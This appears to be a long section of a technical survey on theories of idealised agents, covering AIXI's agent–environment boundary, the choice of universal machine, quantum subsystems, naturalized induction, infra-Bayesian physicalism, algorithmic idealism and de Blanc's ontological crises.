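- An agent has a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. In a learning program, the boundary may enclose a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and quantities such as the best policy can change with it.
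- It is the source of its own actions. Kenton and colleagues' method identifies the source only relative to a choice of variables.
- It has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing exactly that.
- It adapts. A fixed policy responds differently to different inputs, so it seems adaptive, but it is also a single function that never changes.

Abel and colleagues call this set of four choices a reference frame. They say their argument is purely philosophical so far, without a mathematical definition of a frame or a formal proof.

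One reply is that choosing a boundary only settles which system we are asking about. If one observer asks about the person and another about the person with the stick, they may both be right about different things. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone. But for AIXI, the boundary is the most important of the four choices, because once the two lists of symbols and the reward are fixed, AIXI's definition supplies everything else.

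A second reply is that the dependence is real but the choices are not arbitrary. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once we choose one, we can measure the speed, and a formula converts it to any other frame. No such formula exists yet for agency, although Garrabrant and colleagues' mathematics relates an agent's options in one frame to those in another.

Some frames are also more useful than others. Orseau and colleagues mention the Go-playing program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of its policy network is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. Saying that the broken thermostat wants 20 degrees predicts nothing we didn't already know. Abel and colleagues recognise that predictive power could be a rule for choosing frames, but leave comparing such rules to future work.

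Other researchers look for agency inside the system, so that whether something is an agent doesn't depend on an observer. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that outward behaviour is not enough to detect agency, because systems that behave alike can work very differently inside. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) looks for a mechanism within the system that initiates its actions, but does not address how a system could determine its own boundary. This approach might show that agency is more than a useful description, but it would not settle where a designer should draw AIXI's boundary.

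Abel and colleagues' argument is convincing as a claim about definitions. The question "is this an agent?" has no answer until we say what counts as a goal and what counts as adapting, but it doesn't follow that every answer is equally good.

### The choice of reference machine

Moving the boundary also changes AIXI's initial beliefs. Suppose the designer counts the program that compresses camera images as part of the environment instead of the agent. Every candidate environment now has to produce compressed images, which changes the length of its description and therefore its weight. Changing the universal machine U has a similar effect, because U determines all the description lengths.

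Leike and Hutter give an example that works like a scrambler on the cable to the robot's motors. Suppose that every program for a machine U′ consists of a bit s followed by a program p for U. U′ runs p with the agent's actual first action if s is 0 and with the opposite action if s is 1. The two versions of each p have the same length and therefore the same weight. Whichever action the agent takes, p receives a 0 in one version and a 1 in the other, so both actions have the same expected reward. With m such bits, the agent is indifferent between its actions for the first m cycles, and if its lifetime is also m, every policy is optimal.

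This machine is artificial, because its shortest program has more than m bits. The dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI expect disaster if it departs from a given policy, requires a less extreme change to the machine. If a program written for U needs only about ten extra bits to run on the modified machine, AIXI will follow that policy until it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

The consequences can last forever. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and its prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets one bit in three right. Its average reward will stay at 1/3, although random guessing would average 1/2. Or suppose Kenton and colleagues' mouse were an AIXI with a dogmatic prior in favour of always going left. On the ice in their example, going left brings the cheese at least a quarter of the time, wherever the cheese usually is. If that is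 enough to keep the agent from trying anything else, it will go left whether or not the cheese is there, and so fail their test for agency. An AIXI with a better U would pass.

Leike and Hutter prove that for any version of the Legg-Hutter score, some choice of the universal machine U brings AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also prove that under some version of the score, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy. These results show that bad choices of U exist, but not that an ordinary programming language would be one. Leike and Hutter also mention exceptions, such as an AIXI that maximizes only the next reward, which succeeds at predicting sequences because later punishments don't affect its choices.

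A natural choice of U would solve the problem, but nobody has found one. The physicist Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate each other, and proved that his method yields no consistent ranking. We could also require that U and some standard machine can run each other's programs with few extra bits, but we would still have to choose the standard machine.

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024), Michael Timothy Bennett makes the related charge that theories such as AIXI separate software from hardware as Descartes separated mind from matter. What a program does depends on the hardware that interprets it, so a program has no performance independent of that hardware. For example, if a technician swaps the cables to a robot's left and right wheels, the same program drives the robot in the opposite direction.

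Bennett's claim goes further than Leike and Hutter's theorems. Leike and Hutter treat a policy as a function from histories to actions, and the performance of such a function in a known environment doesn't depend on U. The choice of U affects which policy AIXI follows and how we average its scores over many environments. Bennett's point applies even to a single, known environment, because code doesn't determine a policy until something interprets it.

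It also raises the question of whether the interpreter belongs to the agent or the environment. If it belongs to the agent, then the agent is a computer together with its program, and its performance is as well defined as any other machine's. If it belongs to the environment, the environment can change how the agent's code runs, which AIXI's definition excludes. The charge therefore counts against claims that a piece of software would be intelligent on any hardware. It doesn't make AIXI's formula inconsistent, because the formula defines a policy without specifying how a machine would carry it out.

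### Dividing a quantum system

If agent and environment are quantum systems, they may be entangled, like the two qubits in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. A physicist can know everything about this pair and still be unable to predict the outcome of any measurement on just one of the qubits. With classical information, anyone who knows the whole also knows each part, just as anyone who knows the full text of a letter knows the text of each page.

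Paolo Zanardi, Daniel Lidar and Seth Lloyd argued in *Quantum Tensor Product Structures Are Observable Induced* (2004) that the division into two halves also depends on which measurements and interactions are available. Two groups of measurements define two subsystems if every measurement in one group is compatible with every measurement in the other and the two groups together are enough to describe the whole system.

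The measurements in the Peres–Mermin square provide an example. For two qubits, the usual groups are Z₁ and X₁ for the first qubit and Z₂ and X₂ for the second. But we can also group them differently:

- Z₁Z₂ and X₂ define a "parity" qubit, which is 0 if the two Z results agree and 1 if they differ.
- X₁X₂ and Z₁ define a "phase" qubit, which is 0 if the two X results agree and 1 if they differ.

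Each measurement in one group is compatible with both measurements in the other. In the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, the Z results always agree and the X results always agree, so the parity and phase qubits are both in the state |0⟩. The state is therefore not entangled under this division, although it is entangled under the usual one.

The reverse also happens. If the first original qubit is in the state |+⟩ and the second in |0⟩, they are not entangled. But the amplitudes of this state for the parity and phase qubits are

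½|00⟩ + ½|01⟩ + ½|10⟩ − ½|11⟩.

If the parity and phase qubits had separate states, the product of the outer two amplitudes would equal the product of the inner two. The products are −1/4 and 1/4, so the qubits are entangled.

Whether an agent is entangled with its environment depends on how we divide the world between them. In a laboratory, we can rarely choose this division freely. If one qubit is in the agent's memory and the other is across the room, the equipment can easily measure each one separately but can't easily measure their parity. Physical access then favours the usual division. But this criterion assumes there is already somebody whose access counts, so it can't by itself tell us which parts of the world form an agent.

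*Agency under indefinite causality* (2025) belongs to a branch of quantum theory in which events need not have a definite order. It starts with data rather than an agent, and treats agents as groupings of inputs and outputs that meet certain consistency conditions. AIXI's definition takes one such grouping as given.

Perrier's Quantum AIXI is more exposed to this problem than AIXI because it gives the agent and the environment their own quantum states. AIXI's formula needs only the probabilities of percepts, however we divide the quantum system that produces them.

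### Are ordinary agents entangled with their surroundings?

Strictly speaking, a robot in a warm room is almost certainly entangled with the air and light around it, because quantum systems that interact generally become entangled. This does not imply that the robot has no real boundary, or that it could exploit the entanglement, for instance to produce Bell correlations.

Using entanglement requires control of everything that shares in it. Suppose a photon hits an entangled pair and joins the entanglement, so that the three together are in the state

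(|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2.

If the photon escapes, the remaining two qubits behave in every measurement like a pair prepared as |00⟩ or |11⟩ by a coin toss, so players who share them can no longer win more than 75% of rounds in the CHSH game. Nobody can use the entanglement without recovering the photon, as with the light that leaves the friend's display. In a warm room, enormous numbers of photons and air molecules have the same effect as this escaping photon.

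Even carefully isolated devices have this problem. Perrier and Bennett note that qubits in current quantum computers lose coherence within microseconds to milliseconds, much faster than an agent typically interacts with its environment. To stay usefully entangled with its surroundings, an agent would need quantum error correction, which takes many additional qubits.

Ordinary probabilities therefore describe everything that passes between a warehouse robot and the room. A boundary around the robot's computer may still fail AIXI's condition for everyday reasons, such as heat, radio interference or a falling anvil.

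## Which theories start from a different picture of observer and world?

AIXI's hypotheses are rules for producing the percepts that cross the boundary from environment to agent, and they need not describe anything behind that boundary. Some researchers prefer to start with a physical world that contains the agent, or with the computations that such a world carries out. The physicist Markus Müller starts with only the observer's own state.

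### A world and a bridge

A hypothesis about a physical world mentions atoms or fields, but not "my camera". To test such a hypothesis against the agent's data, the agent also needs a bridge hypothesis, which specifies what part of the world carries the data and how to read them. Naturalized induction is the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner.

For example, suppose a world consists of 1,024 cells, each light or dark, that change by a fixed rule. The agent's percept is a single bit, which depends on the state of one cell. A program for the rule and the initial pattern doesn't specify which cell that is. Specifying the cell takes 10 bits, and specifying whether light counts as 0 or 1 takes one more. If the world's program has 200 bits, the complete hypothesis has 211, so its weight is about 1/2,000 of the weight the world's program would get alone.

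If the cells behave like independent coin tosses, each percept rules out about half of the wrong bridges, and 20 percepts will almost certainly leave only the right one. But if the agent's sensor is cell A, and a neighbouring cell B has always had the same colour as A, the percepts so far cannot distinguish the two bridges. If B's address is three bits shorter than A's, the agent believes with probability 8/9 that B is its sensor. It will then wrongly expect darkness if somebody covers B.

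The bridge for a real robot would be much longer. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel point out that it would have to translate something like a quantum wavefunction into a camera's pixel values, and motor signals back into physics. They think this probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. Hutter estimated that locating a person in the universe takes only 111 bits, but that doesn't include translating the state of the person's brain into experiences.

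A defender of AIXI can reply that a long bridge does little harm, because Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about as many serious mistakes as the bridge has bits. Kosoy and Appel answer that practical learners may make far more. For example, an agent rewarded only for entering the right 20-bit password may need about a million attempts to learn those 20 bits.

Another of their objections applies even to an agent with unlimited computing power. "If every pixel goes black, the laws of physics change" is a short addition to a hypothesis about percepts, so AIXI gives it a fair amount of weight. Covering the camera with a towel therefore seems risky to AIXI. In terms of particles, a black camera image is a very complicated event, so a physical law that depended on it would have a long description. AIXI can learn that towels are harmless by trying one, but the same doubt applies to every other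 simple pattern of pixels it has not yet seen.

In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) asks what a theory of naturalized induction would have to define. It would need a set of possible worlds, presumably those that contain the learner, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of when a world contains a given algorithm. The set must also include the real world, whose physics may differ from current theories as much as those differ from Newton's. The theory would need a standard of success, but a learner might build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict, and it is unclear whether either should improve its score. The theory would also need a way to give simple worlds more weight.

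Limiting the length and running time of the hypotheses doesn't make the problem easier. Suppose a learner considers only programs shorter than l bits that take at most t steps per cycle, as AIXItl does. Running all of these takes the learner more than t steps per cycle, so any program that simulates a world containing the learner also takes more than t steps. The learner therefore assigns zero probability to every world that contains it. Soares concludes that an embedded agent must reason about worlds it cannot compute.

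He also describes a game in which the agent's thinking has physical effects. A box contains ten prizes. The agent can take one prize, or crack a code and take all ten. Cracking the code requires so much computation that the agent's processor may heat up, and the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer detects the heat. AIXI's environments receive the agent's actions but not the computation used to choose them, so they can't represent this game properly.

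### Hypotheses as sets of distributions

Kosoy and Appel's theory is a proposed solution to the problem of naturalized induction, and it starts from a different kind of belief. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as a theory for situations where we can't assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

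An infra-Bayesian hypothesis Θ is a set of probability distributions. The agent doesn't consider any member of the set more likely than another, and it judges a prospect by the worst expected loss in the set:

Θ(L) = max over all θ in Θ of Σ θ(x) · L(x),

where L(x) is the loss if x happens.

For example, suppose that every second bit in a sequence is 0, and that the other bits come from a process too complicated for the agent to model. A Bayesian agent needs probabilities for the complicated bits as well. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis "every second bit is 0" contains every distribution with this property, so it is true even if the process is incomputable or involves the agent itself. If each wrong guess adds a loss of 1, the agent can guess 0 on the regular bits and lose nothing. It can guess the others by tossing a fair coin, which limits its expected loss to 1/2 per bit if those bits don't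 depend on the toss.

Wyeth and Hutter used a similar set of distributions when they interpreted AIXI's missing probability as ignorance. In infra-Bayesianism, a single hypothesis can leave any part of the world unspecified, which suits an agent too small to describe its whole world.

### Which computations does a world run?

A physicalist hypothesis is a set of joint distributions over a physical state x and a table y of the outputs of a finite list of programs. The agent may be uncertain about these outputs, just as we may not know whether some large number is prime.

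Kosoy and Appel then define a "bridge transform", which derives what such a hypothesis implies about which programs the world runs. Intuitively, a world runs a program if something physical depends on the program's output.

Consider one program, whose output is 0 or 1, and a world that consists of a single lamp. The agent has no idea what the output is, but it knows how the lamp depends on it:

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
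|---|---|---|
| If the output is 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| If the output is 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The numbers in the last row add up to 0.3. This is the part of the lamp's behaviour that could be the same for both outputs, and it is the highest probability the transform allows for "the world doesn't run this program". This maximum would be 1 if the lamp's behaviour didn't depend on the output, and 0 if the lamp displayed the output without error.

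In general, the transform adds a set α to each pair (y, x). The set contains y and every other table that the physical facts leave open. A distribution over y, α and x belongs to the transform if it passes a test for every rule s that replaces one table with another:

1. Replace y with s(y), leaving α and x as they are.
2. Discard every case in which s(y) is not in α.
3. Check that the original hypothesis allows at least the remaining probability for each combination of table and physical state.

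So we may change the output of a program that the world doesn't run, and the physics must still make sense. In the lamp example, if we gave a probability of 0.4 to cases in which α contains both outputs, the lamp would have to be on too often for output 0 or off too often for output 1.

The test works only if we are uncertain about the outputs. Kosoy explains in a comment that if we ask whether the universe is running "2 + 2", the answer is always yes, because we already know the result. If we use a single distribution instead of a set, the transform implies that more or less every program is always running.

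The list of programs includes the agent's own program applied to each possible history. A history counts as real if the world runs the agent's program on it and on all its earlier parts. The agent can therefore locate itself by finding its own program running in the world, without a bridge hypothesis. Because a world may contain one copy of the agent, several, or none, the agent can favour theories that explain its existence, such as evolution, whereas AIXI assumes that it exists.

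The agent's losses depend on which programs the world runs and what they output, whereas AIXI's rewards depend on its percepts. A selfish agent assigns a loss to each history its own program could go through. An agent that wants gliders in Conway's Game of Life assigns losses to simulations of the game, and cares about which of these the world runs.

The theory avoids the added complexity of a bridge by assuming that the agent has access to its own source code. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that a selfish agent in the theory is equivalent to a percept-based agent with an unusual prior, but specifying that prior requires the agent's source code, which AIXI lacks because it is incomputable.

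Most of the results concern the transform itself. Another result is that the physicalist loss equals the ordinary one if agent and environment are separate and the environment never simulates the agent in situations that don't occur. None of the results establishes that a physicalist agent learns faster than AIXI, although faster learning was part of the motivation.

### The more computations, the better

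The transform can show that a world runs a given program, but never that it doesn't, because a closer look at the physics might always reveal another computation. Combined with worst-case reasoning, this has a strange effect on what the agent can want.

Kosoy illustrates it with an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Suppose its designer considers the red room terrible and the green one pleasant, and chooses the losses in the second column:

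| Experiences that the world runs | Intended loss | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Red only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Green only | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent can't rule out further computations, so the loss for each row is the highest intended loss among all rows that contain at least the same experiences. Even if the world seems to run neither experience, the red room may still exist somewhere, so the worst-case loss is 0.9. The designer wanted the agent to prefer non-existence to the red room, but the agent is indifferent between them.

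Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle: running more computations can never make things worse. It implies that, for a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and an additional copy never does harm. In their main example of a selfish agent, only the best-off copy counts. This matches the wish Lewis attributed to people who will divide, "let at least one of us survive". The principle doesn't fit human values, because most people can imagine lives worse than death.

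Kosoy and Appel offer several responses. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution never required it, or the formalism may be wrong. An agent that seems to prefer death may really doubt that death is the end, because it has never died before. We could also accept the principle. They also argue that a machine with monotonic values would rarely go badly wrong, because it would err mainly when the only alternative to destroying everything was even worse. This is not very reassuring, because they also describe a machine that serves several people by creating a separate world for each. One person's world might contain things that another considers atrocities, and the machine would ignore the harm.

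*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the principle follows from infra-Bayesianism itself, given some additional assumptions, and not from physicalism. The post considers this a significant flaw in infra-Bayesianism.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the principle by changing the transform to start from the distributions in which the physical world reveals as little as possible about the programs' outputs. Under the new transform, a program can count as not running. A designer can then rate the red room as worse than non-existence, and can take into account copies other than the best-off one.

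A drawback of the change is that learning a fact can introduce a possibility that the agent had excluded. In a world with a single physical state, for example, if the agent knows nothing about a program's output, the new transform implies that the world doesn't run the program. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the transform implies that the world does run it. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. Nobody has settled whether it does, because the theory still doesn't explain how a physicalist agent learns.

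### Quantum mechanics without a chosen observer

In *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the physical state consists of the results of all possible measurements on the joint system of the agent and its surroundings. The Born rule gives the probabilities for each measurement separately. The hypothesis leaves open how the results of different measurements are related, because quantum mechanics gives no joint distribution for incompatible measurements. The joint system never collapses, and the agent's policy serves as the unknown program.

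Suppose the agent makes a 0/1 measurement on a qubit in the state |+⟩ and then takes one of two actions. If we change what its program does after a 1, we change only the half of the joint state in which the agent saw 1. The old and new joint states then overlap with an amplitude of 1/2. The best possible measurement separates them by √(1 − 1/4), or about 0.87, compared with 0.7 for the lamp's two cases. So the probability that no copy of the agent sees a 1 is at most 0.13, while the textbook rule gives 1/2. The probability that no copy sees a 0 has the same limit, so the probability that there are copies seeing each result is at least 0.73.

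This is close to the many-worlds interpretation, except that some branches may not exist. The theory agrees with the Born rule in the long run. If a series of results is very improbable under that rule, the highest probability that no copy sees it is close to 1. If the agent can always get from any situation to any other, the lowest average loss it can achieve approaches the lowest achievable under the Born rule. The agreement can fail when the first measurement decides everything that follows, because the physicalist agent gives the better branch more weight than the Born rule does. In the Wigner's friend thought experiment, the agent chooses the action that is best if the laboratory's quantum state never collapses.

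The model is a first test and not yet an interpretation of quantum mechanics. It still divides the world into agent and environment by hand, a division the theory was meant to avoid. Kosoy, who now calls the theory formal computational realism, says in a later comment that the result needs to be rechecked for the non-monotonic version.

### Starting from the observer

Müller's theory, algorithmic idealism, has no physical world among its basic concepts. It begins with an observer's present state, which we can picture as a string of bits that contains everything the observer sees and remembers. Algorithmic probability determines the chances of the next state. In the simplest version, the state x is a complete record of the past, and the chance that the next bit is b is

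M(xb) / M(x),

where M is the normalised universal mixture for a source that receives no actions. AIXI uses such a mixture to express its uncertainty about an environment. In algorithmic idealism it is the basic law, with no environment behind it.

In the 2026 talk *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller motivates this starting point with private experiments, whose results perhaps only one observer can see. We normally predict what we will see by determining our place in the world, calculating how the world will change, and reading off what happens at that place. Müller argues that this method sometimes fails.

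In an example from his work with Caroline Jones, a machine in a sealed laboratory duplicates Freya. Wigner asks her which side of the room she is on, and the experiment destroys whichever copy answers more slowly. If Wigner doesn't know about the duplication, he will treat "what Freya saw" as a single quantity with an unknown value. But there were two Freyas who saw different things, so no such quantity exists.

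Müller uses the name Restriction A for the general claim that, for some experiments, our physical theories give no joint distribution for the future observations of all the agents involved. If there is only one agent, as in duplication, it can't use physics to work out what to expect. If there are several, each may have good predictions, but these predictions don't come from a single set of facts. He cites Wigner's friend as an example. The version with Charlie has a joint distribution if we accept faster-than-light influences, so it supports Restriction A only for people who reject them.

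The convergence theorem for Solomonoff's predictor M shows why an observer of this kind may still seem to live in a stable world. Let μ be a computable rule that generates the observer's records, such as a simulation of physics plus an instruction for reading one person's record. With probability one under μ, the predictions of M approach those of μ. Because μ has a weight of about 2^−K(μ) in M, the records for which this happens have a total probability of at least about 2^−K(μ) under M.

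So there is at least this chance that the observer's experiences will eventually look as if μ were producing them. The result requires μ to be computable and the state to preserve the past, and it holds only in the limit. It doesn't guarantee that every observer ends up in a simple world, because the minimum chances for all such worlds add up to less than one.

Different observers usually agree for the same reason. Suppose Alice's experiences follow a simulated world that also contains a record belonging to Bob. The world's rule for Bob gives one set of probabilities for his next observation, and M applied to Bob's state gives another. If Bob's record is typical of that rule, M's predictions approach the rule's as the record grows, and their total disagreement is at most roughly proportional to the rule's length. Alice can then treat Bob as a fellow inhabitant of her world.

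They may differ if Bob's record is very atypical or too short to identify the rule, as it might be if he is a newly created simulation. They also differ when Bob dies. If an anvil falls on him in Alice's world, his record there ends, but the law still assigns chances that add up to one to his possible next states. In such cases, observing Bob doesn't tell Alice what he should expect.

The theory also answers the question about copied robots that AIXI's formula left open. The chances of each next state depend only on the present state and the possible next states, so making more copies doesn't by itself change them. But the answer depends on the universal machine U, and a duplication may happen only once, so a long record can't correct a poor choice of U. For prediction, U can be chosen for convenience, but a law of nature requires a particular U, and Müller's attempt to rank universal machines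 didn't single one out.

A realist can also object that the theorem derives a simple world from a law that already favours simple strings, so it may only have moved the assumption of simplicity from the world to the observer. The law is hard to test too, because it is supposed to agree with ordinary physics where everyone can see the results, and its unusual predictions concern experiments that outsiders can't check. Müller replies that somebody privately sees the result of every public experiment as well, so a theory of private observations is a natural extension of physics. That justifies looking for such a theory, but it doesn't show that the theory should be based on algorithmic probability.

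### What can a goal refer to when the model of the world changes?

AIXI's reward is part of its percepts, so new theories about the world don't change what the reward means. But they can change the meaning of goals that are about the world itself. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) describes an agent that believes in classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the motion of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an account of what exists.

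His method works for models with finitely many hidden states. Each action changes the state with certain probabilities, and each state produces observations with certain probabilities. The method looks for a map φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. If U is the old utility function, the new utility of a state is the expected value of U under the distribution φ assigns to that state.

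The method finds φ together with a second map that leads back from the old model to the new one. It chooses both so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. If we translate a new state into the old model, take an action there and translate the result back, we should end up close to what the new model predicts for that action. The two models should also predict similar observations. The method measures the errors by relative entropy and minimises their sum.

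In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A computer search produced the map in the second column below. The last column is for an agent with more gradual preferences, which valued the four old cells at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

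| New cell | Old cell | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility with gradual preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The program produced sensible results without being told which cells correspond. For a move right from new cell 4, the map translates the starting cell to old cell 3, the move leads to old cell 4, and translating back correctly gives new cell 5. The old model is less helpful for the middle cell, new cell 3. This cell becomes old cell 2 or 3, the move leads to old cell 3 or 4, and translating back gives the correct answer, new cell 4, a probability of only 0.36. No map can avoid all such errors, because the old corridor is too short.

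De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. The search found several solutions of different quality, and he reports the best of ten runs. The method also requires the agent to keep the same sensors and motors. Kosoy notes that it doesn't apply to quantum mechanics, whose model lacks the required form, so it can't resolve the crisis over atoms and temperature.

Kosoy and Appel regard any map from new physics to old concepts as another bridge, with the same drawbacks as a bridge to percepts. They instead define a goal in terms of computations. The designer of an agent that values diamonds chooses a theory of physics in which diamonds have a clear definition, and the agent then cares about whether the world runs simulations of diamonds in that theory. The definition stays the same when the agent's own theory of physics changes.

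But the designer still has to choose the theory. A definition of diamond by chemical properties and one by quantum structure may agree in our universe but differ in others. The agent also has to find the chosen computations in the new physics. If real physical processes don't carry out the designer's diamond physics exactly, it is unclear whether a real diamond counts. Kosoy and Appel leave open how to handle theories of physics that involve chance.

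Algorithmic idealism does not start from external objects. An agent that accepted it could have goals about its own future states, but a goal about other people would have to refer to patterns in the world that its experiences come to resemble. Those people's own chances of reaching various future states may differ from the chances this world implies for them, so the agent would also have to decide which chances it cares about.

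AIXI avoids these difficulties because the set of possible percepts is the same in every theory it might come to believe. The drawback is that AIXI has no reason to refuse a delusion box.

| Approach | What it treats as basic | What its authors have proved | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Actions and percepts | Predictions converge if the true environment is a candidate | The agent's place in the world |
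| Naturalized induction | A world that contains the learner | Nothing comparable yet | When a world contains an algorithm, and how to score the learner |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Programs' outputs and which programs a world runs | Consistency of the transform, and agreement with ordinary agents in separate environments | How the agent learns, and which prior it should use |
| Algorithmic idealism | The observer's state and algorithmic probability | A computable world can emerge in the limit, with a minimum chance that depends on its complexity | The universal machine, and what counts as an observer's state |
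| De Blanc's translation | Two finite models with the same sensors and motors | No theorem, but a sensible result in one example | Quantum models, large models and changed sensors |
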